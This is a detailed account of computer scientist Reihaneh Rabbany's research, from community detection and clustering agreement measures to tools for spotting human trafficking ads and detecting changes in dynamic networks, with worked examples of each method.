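# Reihaneh Rabbany's career, from Alberta to McGill, Mila and the Complex Data Lab

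## Graduate work at the University of Alberta on communities in networks, up to 2016

Reihaneh Rabbany is a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal who studies networks and the data that online societies produce. She heads the Complex Data Lab and is a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute. She also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research-funding appointment under Canada's national AI strategy.

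A network, or graph, is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). The nodes may be people and the edges their messages, or the nodes proteins and the edges their interactions. Most real networks contain communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Community detection, which Rabbany also called community mining in her early papers, is the task of finding these groups by algorithm. Much of her graduate research was about how to judge whether the communities an algorithm finds are good. If a correct grouping is known, the algorithm's result can be compared with it using a clustering agreement measure, a number for how similar two groupings of the same items are.

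Rabbany earned a BSc in computer engineering at Amirkabir University of Technology in Iran, according to her profile at the Centre for the Study of Democratic Citizenship, a Canadian research centre. She then moved to the University of Alberta in Edmonton, where Osmar Zaïane supervised her MSc and PhD. She wrote her MSc thesis, *Community Mining and Its Applications in Educational Environment* (2010), and her PhD thesis, *Modular Structure of Complex Networks* (2016), under the fuller surname Rabbany khorasgani.

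### Top Leaders

Top Leaders, the algorithm in Rabbany's master's thesis, adapts k-medoids, a common method for grouping data points. The user sets the number of groups, k, and k-medoids picks k points as representatives. It attaches every other point to the nearest representative, chooses a better representative within each group, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. In Rabbany's version, the representatives are leaders and the other nodes are followers. Nodes in a network have no coordinates, so she needed a substitute for distance.

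She took it from the diffusion of innovations, a sociological theory of how new ideas and habits spread. Earlier research on social networks had found that people are more likely to join a group the more friends they have in it, and more likely again if those friends know one another. Her measure, intersection closeness or iCloseness, turns this into arithmetic. Take the neighbourhood of a node (the node itself and everything one link away) and the neighbourhood of a leader, and let S be the set of nodes they share. Then

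iCloseness = |S| + density(S)

where |S| is the number of shared nodes and the density is the fraction of possible links among them that exist. Since the density never exceeds 1, the count does nearly all the work and the density mostly settles ties.

The algorithm then runs like this:

1. Choose k starting leaders. Begin with the node that has the most links and go down the ranking, skipping any node whose iCloseness to an existing leader is above 5, because the two probably belong to the same community.
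2. Attach each remaining node to the leader with the highest iCloseness. If leaders tie, widen the neighbourhoods to two links and compare again. A node that is still tied counts as a hub between communities, and a node that shares too little with every leader counts as an outlier.
3. In each community, make the member with the most links inside it the new leader.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the leaders stop changing.

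The choice of starting leaders greatly affects the results. Rabbany tested several ways of choosing them on a network of American college football teams, where the conferences serve as the correct communities. She scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. Random leaders averaged 0.39, the best-connected nodes scored 0.83, and the spaced-out leaders of step 1 scored 0.98.

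A standard test case is Zachary's karate club, a friendship network of 34 people who split into two clubs after a quarrel. With the number of groups, k, set to two, Top Leaders recovered the split exactly. FastModularity, a popular algorithm that determines the number of groups itself, found three and scored 0.68. On artificial networks of 5,000 nodes, Top Leaders with the correct k averaged 0.94, against 0.88 for the best of three rivals. Rabbany khorasgani slightly overstated her results when she concluded that, given k, the method always outperforms its competitors. On a network of political blogs, FastModularity scored 0.892 and Top Leaders, with the correct k of two, scored 0.882. On the football network, a rival called SCAN had a perfect score and Top Leaders scored 0.988.

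Rabbany named the need to specify k, the number of communities, as the method's major drawback. She suggested taking the number from another algorithm, but other algorithms disagree widely. On the artificial networks, FastModularity found about 13 communities on average and CFinder about 1,183. Even so, using either count did little harm on those networks, where Top Leaders scored 0.95 with CFinder's count and 0.89 with FastModularity's.

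### Meerkat-ED

The second half of the master's thesis presents Meerkat-ED, a toolbox for instructors of online courses. A course forum can collect thousands of messages in a few months, and the course software of the time showed instructors little beyond how often each student had posted. Rabbany was already one of the eight authors behind *Meerkat* (Chen, Fagnan and colleagues, 2010), which presented a general program for drawing social networks and finding communities in them.

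Meerkat-ED builds two networks from the forum's records. In the student network, an edge joins two students who exchanged messages, and its weight is the number of messages. A circular chart places the most active students nearest the centre. In the term network, the nodes are noun phrases, and an edge joins two phrases that occur in the same sentence. The program repeatedly splits the term network into communities, stopping when the pieces are small or a further split would be poor, and treats each community as a topic. An instructor can select a student to see which topics that student took part in. Rabbany used FastModularity for the splitting rather than Top Leaders, which would have needed the number of topics in advance.

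She tried the toolbox on one 2010 Alberta class on electronic health records, after replacing the students' names. The instructor reported that it was easy to spot influential students and quiet ones. This is one person's impression of one class, so it is better evidence that the tool was convenient than that it showed participation accurately. She returned to the subject with Samira ElAtia, Mansoureh Takaffoli and Zaïane in *Collaborative Learning of Students in Online Discussion Forums* (2013). In her doctoral thesis, she also followed student groups over time and found one that split after its central member moved to another group, though she identified such events by hand.

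### Judging communities without a correct answer

In most real applications nobody knows the correct communities, and researchers do not even agree on an exact definition of a community. They usually rely on modularity, which is the fraction of edges inside communities minus the fraction expected if the edges were placed at random while every node kept its number of edges. For example, if two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, are joined by an edge between nodes 3 and 4, and each triangle is a community, six of the seven edges lie inside communities. The expected fraction is one half, so the modularity is 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36. Moving node 3 into the other community lowers it to 0.12.

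Modularity tends to merge small communities in a large network, and random networks with no communities can score high on it. Rabbany therefore adapted quality criteria from the older literature on clustering ordinary data points. She replaced geometric distance with measures computed from the edges, such as the length of the shortest path or the overlap between two nodes' neighbours. She also replaced the average of a group, which does not exist for nodes, with the member that has the smallest total distance to the others. Combining the criteria with the measures gave 645 candidate criteria.

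To rank the criteria, she still needed networks whose correct communities were known. For each network she made 100 groupings of varying quality by randomly merging and splitting the correct communities and swapping nodes between them. A criterion uses only the network and the grouping, so she checked whether it ranked the groupings in the same order as a direct comparison with the correct communities. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical.

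The Z-index usually performed best. It adds up how close the nodes within each community are and measures, in standard deviations, how far that total is from the total expected from random pairs.

| Test networks | Best version of the Z-index | Modularity | Modularity's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four real networks | 0.925 | 0.878 | 38 |
| Ten artificial networks, clear communities | 0.960 | 0.893 | 30 |
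| The same ten, only groupings close to correct | 0.826 | 0.589 | 207 |
| Artificial networks, blurred communities | 0.839 | 0.854 | 1 |

The gap on the real networks is narrow, and the top 24 criteria in that ranking are all the Z-index with different closeness measures, so the choice of closeness measure hardly matters there. Modularity is weak mainly at telling a good grouping from a slightly better one, which is what someone tuning a decent algorithm needs. But modularity did best overall when 40 per cent of a node's links, instead of 10, led outside its community. Rabbany concluded that no criterion is best in every case and that choosing one is about as hard as finding the communities.

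Those rankings, however, depend on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how close each grouping is to the correct one. Under the Jaccard index, the Z-index that ranked 1st on the real networks drops to 148th, below modularity at 110th. The agreement measures therefore needed examining too, and she did this in the next chapter.

### Comparing two groupings

Suppose the correct communities of the six nodes are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and an algorithm returns {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. The Rand index is the fraction of the 15 pairs of nodes on which the two groupings agree, meaning that both put the pair in the same community or both separate it.

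| | Together in the algorithm's grouping | Apart in the algorithm's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| **Together in the correct grouping** | 4 (1–2, 4–5, 4–6, 5–6) | 2 (1–3, 2–3) |
| **Apart in the correct grouping** | 3 (3–4, 3–5, 3–6) | 6 (all the rest) |

The groupings agree on 4 + 6 of the 15 pairs, so the Rand index is 10/15 = 0.67, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. The correct grouping puts 6 pairs together and the algorithm's puts 7, so random groupings with the same sizes would share 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs on average. The adjusted index subtracts 2.8 from the 4 pairs that both groupings put together, then divides by the largest difference it allows for, taking the average of 6 and 7 as the maximum number of shared pairs: (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

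This calculation does not use the edges, so both scores would be the same if the algorithm had misplaced node 1 instead of node 3. But in the network of two triangles, moving node 3 changes whether three edges run within or between groups, while moving node 1 changes this for only two. One remedy in the thesis is to weight each node by its number of edges before measuring the overlaps. Rabbany applied it to a close variant of the adjusted index that uses squares in place of pair counts. Without the weights, this variant gives 0.44 for either mistake, but with them it gives 0.33 for misplacing node 3 and 0.51 for misplacing node 1.

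She also proposed counting the edges that two communities share, and a version that compares how the two groupings sort the edges. In her nine-node example, the ordinary adjusted index gives 0.556 whether the algorithm misplaces a node with three edges or one with seven, while the edge-sorting version gives 0.744 for the first error and 0.417 for the second. In her tests on standard artificial networks, though, including the edges left the order of the algorithms broadly the same and mostly changed the size of the gaps between them.

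The usual formulas have a more basic problem when communities overlap, as when a person belongs to both a family and a workplace. These formulas start from a table of how many nodes each community in one grouping shares with each community in the other. The table cannot distinguish a real overlap from a disagreement, so a grouping with overlaps gets less than a perfect score when compared with itself. Existing fixes also had flaws. The omega index gives a pair of nodes credit only if the pair shares exactly the same number of communities in both groupings. Overlapping versions of normalised mutual information, a popular measure from information theory, match each community with its best counterpart and ignore whatever is left over.

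Rabbany's solution was to count how many communities each pair of nodes shares in each grouping and compare the two resulting matrices. Identical groupings always score 1, and when communities don't overlap, the result equals the squared variant of the adjusted Rand index. In one small example, one of two candidate groupings is plainly closer to the correct one. Her measure scores that candidate higher, 0.49 to 0.25, while the adjusted omega index scores it lower, 0.19 to 0.22. Matrices covering every pair of nodes are slow to handle in large networks, so she also derived an equivalent formula that needs only the overlaps between communities. She and Zaïane published the generalised measures in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2015. A paper on the faster index, still under review when she finished the thesis, appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2017.

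### FARZ and the supply of test networks

All of this requires networks with known communities, but real ones are few and mostly small. Researchers usually make artificial ones with a generator called LFR, named after Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi. LFR builds a random network, assigns the nodes to communities, and then rewires edges until a fixed share of each node's links lead outside its community. Rabbany objected that this adds communities to a finished network, when they should shape it from the start. The resulting networks also have too few triangles, and every node has the same share of outside links, unlike in real networks.

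FARZ, the alternative in the thesis, grows a network one node at a time:

- A new node joins a community with a probability that rises with the community's size, so that a few become large.
- The new node makes one link, and then randomly chosen nodes already in the network make a set number of further links.
- Each link stays inside the node's own community with probability β, and otherwise goes to another one.
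- Within the chosen community, the likelier partners are nodes that share neighbours with the first. A separate setting makes nodes prefer partners with a similar number of links, as in many social networks, or a very different number, as in some biological ones.

The name comes from the initials of the authors' surnames (Fagnan, Abnar, Rabbany, Zaïane) and is also an Arabic word for sorting.

The change of generator altered the ranking of algorithms. Infomap, which looks for groups where a random walker would linger, had done best among the selected algorithms on LFR networks. On FARZ networks of the social type, it did poorly when β was below 0.9, and FastModularity did best. Of four algorithms for overlapping communities, only COPRA performed adequately, and only while fewer than a fifth of the nodes overlapped. Whether these rankings are a better guide than the LFR rankings depends on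 how realistic FARZ networks are. Rabbany khorasgani compared them with four real networks, but she compared the patterns inside communities with only one, a network of political blogs. She stated as an assumption that success on a realistic test network predicts success on real data.

Some researchers avoid artificial networks by treating a known attribute of the nodes as the correct answer. Rabbany tested this approach on Facebook friendships at 100 American universities. Walktrap, another algorithm that uses random walks, agreed best with students' year and Infomap with their dormitory, so which algorithm ranks first would depend on the attribute chosen. She proposed using attributes as guidance instead, by running Top Leaders with many values of k and keeping the communities that best fit the attribute of interest. Having to supply k, previously a drawback, then allows a choice among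 several reasonable views of one network. She pointed out that this also makes it unfair to compare Top Leaders' agreement with the attribute to that of algorithms that did not use it.

### Her own papers and shared ones

The preface to Rabbany's doctoral thesis lists 19 published articles, chapters and conference papers, some of them versions of the same work. She is first author of 12, which she describes as her original work under Zaïane's supervision. These 12 include the papers on quality criteria, agreement measures, student forums and attributes.

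Her part in the other seven was smaller. Takaffoli led two papers on communities that change over time, and Rabbany contributed to the discussion of the methods and their evaluation and to the writing. She mainly did the literature review for a 2015 paper on generating networks whose nodes have attributes. For a 2014 paper on the travelling salesman problem and graph partitioning, presented at the machine-learning conference NIPS, she designed and ran the partitioning experiments. Her share of the work on FARZ is less clear because the preface to her thesis gives no separate account of who did what. The generator fills most of a chapter of the thesis, but the paper, then under review, listed Justin Fagnan as first author and Rabbany as third.

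## Postdoctoral work at Carnegie Mellon and the research on human trafficking that began there

After her doctorate, Rabbany was a postdoctoral fellow in the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University. Her main co-authors there were Artur Dubrawski and Christos Faloutsos. She joined McGill in July 2018, according to the McGill School of Computer Science's *Introduction to New SOCS Professors* (2019).

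In Alberta she had mostly run algorithms on whole networks and scored the results against known communities. At Carnegie Mellon she also worked on a tool for police investigators who have one suspicious escort advertisement and want to find the others in the same case.

### Few labels and misleading tests

The tool came out of Memex, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA for searching web content that ordinary search engines handle badly. Carnegie Mellon's part ran from September 2014 to March 2018 and focused on human trafficking. Traffickers advertise their victims on the same websites as people who sell sex voluntarily, and there are far too many ads for people to read them all.

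Several Memex teams trained classifiers to pick out trafficking ads, but reliable examples were scarce. Marinus Analytics, a company that grew out of a Carnegie Mellon laboratory, collected about 600 phone numbers tied to trafficking investigations, and the teams used phone numbers to label the ads. The classifiers looked accurate at first, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning for Adaptable Heterogeneous Indexing and Search* (2018), Dubrawski's final report on the project, explains that their scores were misleading because ads with the same number or nearly the same text ended up in both the training and test data. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising copies.

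In spring 2016 the teams tested their classifiers on separate data, and other teams' models did little better than chance. Carnegie Mellon's held up because the team had trained it on only one ad from each group sharing a phone number. The team also found that an ad's source website alone was often sufficient to separate positive examples from negative ones. This pattern came from how the data was collected and would not help with new ads.

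### Active search from a single lead

Rabbany's method uses the investigator's answers about the case at hand, so it does not need a large stock of labelled ads. An early version appeared in a workshop paper, *Active Link Inference for Case Building Investigation* (Rabbany, Bayani and Dubrawski, 2017). The full paper, *Active Search of Connections for Case Building and Combating Human Trafficking* (Rabbany, Bayani and Dubrawski, 2018), appeared at the data-mining conference KDD and presented an algorithm called RedThread.

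RedThread works on a network whose nodes are the ads and the pieces of evidence in them, such as a particular phone number or address. An edge joins each ad to every piece of evidence it contains, so two ads are connected if they share one. Each type of evidence has a weight for how much it matters when two ads share evidence of that type.

The investigator starts the case with one ad as the lead. The algorithm ranks other ads by the total strength of their connections to the case and shows the investigator a high-ranking one to mark as relevant or not. A relevant ad joins the case, and its evidence can then lead to further ads. Either response changes the weights, and the algorithm ranks the ads again.

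The following example is invented, and its arithmetic is simplified. Ad A, the lead, gives a phone number and the first name Mia. Every type of evidence starts with a weight of 1, and an ad's score is the sum of the weights of the evidence it shares with the case.

| Ad | Evidence in it | Score at the start | After "no" to C | After "yes" to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A's phone number, Hotel X | 1 | 1 | in the case |
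| C | the name Mia | 1 | rejected | rejected |
| D | the name Mia | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | Hotel X | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B, C and D start out tied, and the system happens to ask about C first. The investigator sees that C is about an unrelated person and answers no, which halves the weight of names and leaves B in front. The investigator then accepts B, which adds Hotel X to the case, so E moves ahead of D even though E shares nothing with the original lead. Accepting B would also raise the weight of phone numbers, which would favour any further ad with A's number.

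RedThread learns how much weight to give individual pieces of evidence as well as whole types of evidence. In the invented case, it could give the name Mia less weight and still treat an unusual name as a good clue. In experiments on millions of ads from one of the largest classified advertising websites, Rabbany and colleagues found that RedThread learned both kinds of weight. They also found that the weights for types could be reused in other cases, so a new investigation need not start from equal weights. The algorithm searches outward from the lead instead of processing the whole network, which makes it fast enough to use during an investigation. It can also show which shared evidence connects a suggested ad to the lead.

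Having an investigator check each ad also helps keep groups of linked ads from growing too large, a common problem in this kind of work. When the Memex team merged related ads automatically, the groups tended to snowball until most of the ads were in one group. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025), by a different research group, reports a similar giant cluster, held together partly by false links, that has to be filtered out. An investigator can stop a false link from spreading, but accepting an ad by mistake would still bring misleading evidence into the case.

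Carnegie Mellon University described active search as a promising first step towards interactive case building. Police did use other tools from the project, including an image search that, according to the report, helped find a child who had run away from foster care.

### Friendship networks with affiliations

Rabbany's other research at Carnegie Mellon was closer to her thesis, in which she had studied how communities relate to attributes such as a student's dormitory. In 2017, she published a measure called proclivity with Dhivya Eswaran, Dubrawski and Faloutsos. It measures how well the attribute value at one end of an edge predicts the value at the other, using a table that counts the edges between nodes with each pair of values. The standard measure, assortativity, identifies networks where nodes always link to others with the same value. But according to Carnegie Mellon, it cannot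 distinguish a network where nodes always link to others with a different value from one where they link at random. Proclivity can, and it also works across two different attributes.

The same four people then studied networks in which each person has many yes-or-no affiliations, such as membership of an online group or a visit to a particular place. Eswaran, Rabbany and colleagues (2019), in *Social-Affiliation Networks*, took data from YouTube, Flickr and two location-sharing services, Brightkite and Gowalla. For each affiliation, they looked only at the people who had it and the friendships among them. They found three power laws, relationships in which one quantity grows as a fixed power of another:

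- **Friendships and members.** The number of friendships grows as the number of members to a power between 1.17 and 1.51. Doubling the members therefore multiplies the friendships by about 2.3 to 2.8.
- **Triangles and members.** A triangle is three people who are all friends with each other. The power is between 1.24 and 1.96, so doubling the members multiplies the triangles by about 2.4 to 3.9.
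- **Spectral radius and triangles.** The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the table of friendships, and it is roughly a measure of how large and dense the main connected part of the group is. It grows as the number of triangles to a power between 0.31 and 0.33.

The third exponent is close to one third because the number of triangles in a network is one sixth of the sum of the cubes of its eigenvalues. If the largest eigenvalue dominates, the number of triangles grows roughly as its cube. Groups that break the pattern may be worth inspecting. One YouTube group stood out because its main part was a giant star, with one person linked to many others who were mostly not friends with each other.

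The lines were fitted to averages over groups of similar size, with correlations above 0.95. Individual groups can lie well away from the line.

SOAR, the model in the same paper, generates artificial networks with these patterns. It starts with two small tables, one of friendships between people and one of people's affiliations. It then repeatedly replaces each entry in a table with a copy of the starting table multiplied by that entry. With five people and four affiliations at the start, eight levels give 5⁸ = 390,625 people and 4⁸ = 65,536 affiliations, about the size of the network in the main test. The entries are probabilities, with a little random noise added to keep the results from being unnaturally regular.

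Eswaran and colleagues proved that the noise-free version of SOAR preserves the three power laws, with the same powers, if the starting network follows them. In tests, SOAR also reproduced two patterns already known from real networks, while two earlier models each missed at least one of the five patterns. SOAR was about 50 times as fast as one of those models on a network with around a million friendships and affiliations.

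### InfoShield

Rabbany continued the trafficking research with Faloutsos after moving to McGill. RedThread needs a lead from an investigator, but *AI and Human Trafficking*, Dawson College's notice for one of her talks, describes a further aim of building a system that searches the available data proactively. InfoShield, presented at the data-engineering conference ICDE in 2021, was a step toward such a system. It searches a whole collection for small groups of similarly worded ads, without needing a lead or labelled examples.

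In *InfoShield*, Lee, Vajiac and colleagues (2021) argued that such groups are a strong sign of organised activity. They cited estimates that a typical pimp controls four to six victims and that more than half of victims have no say in their ads, so one person often writes the ads for several people. Meng-Chieh Lee and Catalina Vajiac shared first authorship. Their co-authors included Cara Jones of Marinus Analytics and Aayushi Kulshrestha, whom Rabbany lists among her master's students at McGill.

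InfoShield finds similar ads by compressing them. Take three messages from the paper that praise a soap, a chair and a hat in otherwise identical sentences, each with a different price. Written out separately, they take 36 words. A shorter way is to store one template, "This is a great (blank), and the (blank) dollar price is great", and then only the words that fill the blanks. That takes 10 words for the template and 6 for the blanks, plus some bookkeeping. The program looks for templates that minimise

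total cost = cost of the templates + cost of the documents, given the templates

with both costs measured in bits. Unrelated documents share too little wording for a template to pay for itself, so they stay outside the groups. The same rule decides where the blanks go. In one group of 23 Spanish tweets about an earthquake, 22 were identical and the last had three different words. InfoShield recorded those words as exceptions because adding blanks to the template would have cost more.

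Comparing every pair of ads would take too long, so a quick first stage finds phrases that are prominent in one ad but rare in the collection. Ads connected by shared phrases form a candidate group. The second stage aligns the ads in each group word by word and keeps a template only if it shortens the total encoding of the ads. The authors call the method parameter-free because users set nothing, although they fixed some values themselves, such as a limit of five words per phrase. In their test, precision didn't change much beyond four words.

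They tested InfoShield on two sets of escort ads. Trafficking10k had 10,265 ads, which experts had labelled one at a time. Cluster Trafficking, which Marinus supplied, had 157,258 ads, which experts had labelled in groups. InfoShield flagged every ad that fitted a template. In the table, precision is the share of flagged ads that the experts had labelled as trafficking, and recall is the share of trafficking ads that the method flagged.

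| Method | Trafficking10k: precision | Trafficking10k: recall | Cluster Trafficking: precision | Cluster Trafficking: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoShield | 84.8% | 50.7% | 85.4% | 99.8% |
| HTDN | 71.4% | 62.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Word2Vec with clustering | 19.4% | 10.7% | 71.7% | 99.5% |
| Doc2Vec with clustering | 25.6% | 10.9% | 74.2% | 98.8% |
| FastText with clustering | 28.4% | 22.4% | 69.6% | 99.6% |

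The last three methods turn text into numbers and group similar results. About 33 per cent of the ads in Trafficking10k carried a trafficking label, and the three methods were less precise than flagging ads at random. InfoShield was more precise than HTDN, a neural network trained on labelled ads. But HTDN had higher recall, meaning it found more of the trafficking ads, and a slightly higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 66.5 to InfoShield's 63.5. McGill University's *Using online ads to spot human trafficking* reported that InfoShield outperformed other algorithms at identifying trafficking ads, which is true of precision but not of recall or F1.

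Lee and colleagues prioritized precision because police lack the time to pursue every case and had abandoned earlier tools that raised too many false alarms. Templates also save time because an officer can read one template instead of every ad in a group. The labels in Trafficking10k were unreliable. Among ads with identical text, 40 per cent had conflicting labels, which Lee and colleagues took as a reason to judge groups instead of single ads.

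On Cluster Trafficking, InfoShield was much better at flagging suspicious ads than at reproducing the experts' groups. It scored 0.43 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between groupings and which Rabbany had examined in Alberta. The best rival scored only 0.16.

Spammers also post near-copies, so similar wording does not prove trafficking. In the Marinus data, most spam groups were large and compressed very well, while the trafficking groups were either somewhat smaller or less uniform. About a third of the ads in both test sets carried a trafficking label, and precision would probably be lower on a website with a smaller share.

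According to Mila, the team also used public Twitter data because publishing the ads would have endangered victims. In that data, the task was to find automated accounts, which often post near-identical messages. InfoShield's F1 scores on two test sets were 92.1 and 92.6, compared with 97.7 and 92.3 for the best earlier methods, some of which also used information such as retweets and posting times. InfoShield processed four million tweets in about eight hours on a laptop.

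Rabbany and Faloutsos returned to the method in a journal article, *DeltaShield* (2023), and worked with Jones again on T-NET (2024), which learns from easily obtained but noisy labels. Other researchers had by then moved to newer techniques. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) describes language models built specifically for these ads to judge whether two texts have the same author.

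## McGill, Mila, the CIFAR chair and the first years of the Complex Data Lab, 2018 to 2021

Rabbany became an assistant professor at McGill's School of Computer Science in July 2018. Mila's profile *Reihaneh Rabbany* still listed her at that rank in November 2026. On 3 December 2018, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) named her one of the first 29 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Six of the 29 were at McGill, according to the McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs*.

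CIFAR later renewed her chair. Its profile *Reihaneh Rabbany* dates the renewal to 2023, but the public announcement came on 13 February 2024. Sandusky (2024), in *CIFAR welcomes five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, named Rabbany, Joelle Pineau and Martha White as three members of the first cohort with renewed funding.

### The chair and the memberships

The chairs go to researchers who hold or are taking up a university post. Canada has three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Each institute nominates researchers, who are then affiliated with it. Rabbany's institute was Mila. According to CIFAR (2018), the first chairs were reviewed by an international scientific committee whose members came from companies such as Google and Microsoft and universities such as Stanford and Princeton.

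The money came from the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a $125 million federal programme that the government chose CIFAR to lead in 2017. Mann (2018), in *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*, reported that $86.5 million of it was for recruiting and retaining researchers. The first 29 chairs received about $30 million, an average of slightly over $1 million each. The McGill Reporter said they were at nine universities. CIFAR's *Nomination de 29 chercheurs à la première cohorte de titulaires d'une chaire* (2018) says ten, but lists chairs at only nine.

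The funding supports the holder's research and student training. It also helps institutes and universities pay for professors and their labs (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*). Terms last five years. In May 2026 the programme had 143 chairs, all funded until at least March 2027.

Rabbany was a core member of Mila by September 2019, when the McGill School of Computer Science introduced her as one. Core academic members are university professors who hold the affiliation alongside that job. Mila also has associate academic members and core industry members. It did not explain how core and associate academic members differ when it announced one new core member and four associates. Rabbany has offices at both Mila and McGill. Mila also helps its professors find students. Applicants for research degrees can submit a supervision request each autumn, which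 Mila says improves their chances of a match.

She is also on the faculty of the Centre for the Study of Democratic Citizenship, which fits her frequent work with political scientists.

### The Complex Data Lab

The Complex Data Lab is a group of professors, researchers and students from McGill, the Université de Montréal and Mila. Rabbany uses "complex data" to mean data that is interconnected, keeps changing and is hard to label, such as the escort ads she had studied at Carnegie Mellon. The lab designs methods for such data, often with specialists in the field it comes from.

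Rabbany's home page lists three master's students who started in 2018. Aayushi Kulshrestha studied organised activity in escort ads and worked on InfoShield. Junhao Wang wrote his thesis on detecting organised groups that spread misinformation on social media. Liheng Ma worked on graph attention networks, neural networks that describe each node by combining information from its neighbours and learning which neighbours matter most. Ma added information about each node's position in the whole graph. Ma's thesis won the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's award for the best master's thesis of 2021.

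Rabbany shared the supervision of many of her early students:

| Student | Started | Co-supervisor | Subject of the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liheng Ma | 2018 | Adriana Romero | Graph attention networks |
| Shenyang (Andy) Huang | 2019 | Guillaume Rabusseau | Machine learning on networks that change over time |
| Kellin Pelrine | 2020 | Jean-François Godbout | AI assistants for checking and finding information |
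| Farimah Poursafaei | 2020 | Zeljko Zilic | Anomalies in cryptocurrency networks |
| Gabrielle Desrosiers-Brisebois | 2020 | Jean-François Godbout | Automated Twitter accounts in the 2021 Canadian election |
| Anne Imouza | 2020 | André Blais | Automated accounts and opinions on COVID-19 in the 2020 US election |

Desrosiers-Brisebois and Imouza were political science students at the Université de Montréal. Godbout, a political scientist there, became a regular co-author and lists his papers with the lab on his website. Pelrine was a computer science student whose co-supervisor was a political scientist.

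Rabbany first taught Network Science, her own field, in autumn 2019 as COMP 596. The course later became COMP 511, and McGill University's *COMP 511 Network Science* lists it under her name for winter 2025. It covers community mining, the subject of her doctorate, as well as ways to rank nodes, compare networks and predict missing links. She also taught Applied Machine Learning from winter 2020.

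### Detecting when a network changes

Most of Rabbany's doctoral research was on networks at a single moment. With Huang, Yasmeen Hitti and Rabusseau, she turned to networks recorded as a series of snapshots, such as one for each day or year, to find the moments when the whole network changes. In *Laplacian Change Point Detection for Dynamic Graphs* (2020), they presented a method called Laplacian Anomaly Detection (LAD). They credited the CIFAR chair programme with supporting the work.

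They distinguished change points, after which the network keeps following a new pattern, from events, which are brief departures from its normal pattern.

Comparing snapshots link by link is difficult because nodes appear and disappear, and two networks can have the same structure with different people in each position. LAD therefore reduces each snapshot to a short list of numbers that does not depend on the order of the nodes. It starts from the Laplacian, a square table with a row and a column for each node. The diagonal gives each node's number of links, and every other entry is −1 if its two nodes are linked and 0 otherwise. If links have weights, the weights replace the ones.

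The eigenvalues of this table, together called its spectrum, are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. They reflect the network's overall structure. For example, the number of zeros in the spectrum equals the number of separate pieces in the network. For directed networks, whose links run one way, LAD uses the closely related singular values instead.

The method then has four steps:

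1. Compute the spectrum of each snapshot and scale it to length 1.
2. Combine the spectra in a short window of recent snapshots into one typical spectrum, roughly a weighted average. Do the same for a longer window.
3. Compare the current spectrum with each typical spectrum, using the score Z = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. A score of 0 means they point in the same direction. Keep the larger of the two scores.
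4. Subtract the previous snapshot's score, and treat any fall as zero. The snapshots with the largest rises are the suspected changes.

The printed formula for step 4 would keep the falls and discard the rises, but the paper's explanation and graphs make the intended rule clear.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Four nodes form a path, 1–2–3–4, for many snapshots. A link then appears between nodes 1 and 4, which turns the path into a ring. The two Laplacians are:

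```
      Path                 Ring
 1  -1   0   0        2  -1   0  -1
-1   2  -1   0       -1   2  -1   0
 0  -1   2  -1        0  -1   2  -1
 0   0  -1   1       -1   0  -1   2
```

The path's eigenvalues are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414, and the ring's are 0, 2, 2 and 4. As lists of coordinates, they have lengths 4 and 4.90. To get the cosine, multiply the matching eigenvalues, add the results and divide by both lengths:

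cos θ = (0 × 0 + 0.586 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 3.414 × 4) / (4 × 4.90) ≈ 0.961

The first ring therefore scores 1 − 0.961 = 0.039. If the short window covers three snapshots and the long one six, the scores develop as follows:

| Snapshot | Short-window score | Long-window score | Larger score | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First ring | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Second ring | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0 |
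| Third ring | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Fourth ring | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |

The score stays above zero for a while because the windows still contain paths, but it rises only at the first ring, so the method ranks snapshots by the rise rather than the score itself. The long window is more useful for slow changes, because a network that drifts a little at each step may never differ much from the last few snapshots, though it differs clearly from older ones.

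Because LAD scales every spectrum to length 1, it can miss a network that becomes busier everywhere at once. If every link doubles in weight, all the eigenvalues double, but the scaled spectrum and the score stay the same.

Huang and colleagues first tested LAD on artificial networks of 500 nodes over 151 snapshots. In one test, the number of communities switched seven times between 4, 10 and 2. In another, three lasting changes alternated with four brief surges of links between communities. A third test used the same changes but redrew all the links at every snapshot, keeping only the underlying communities.

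They also used two real networks with known dates of interest. One recorded messages among 1,899 students at the University of California, Irvine, over 196 days. The other linked US senators who sponsored the same bills, with one snapshot per two-year Congress. The table gives the share of known changes that appeared among each method's highest-ranked snapshots.

| Test | LAD | EdgeMonitoring | Activity vector | TensorSplat |
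|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting changes | 100% | 100% | 71.4% | 28.5% |
| Lasting changes and brief events | 100% | 100% | 0% | 14.2% |
| The same, with links redrawn | 100% | 0% | 0% | 57.1% |
| Student messages | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| US Senate | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

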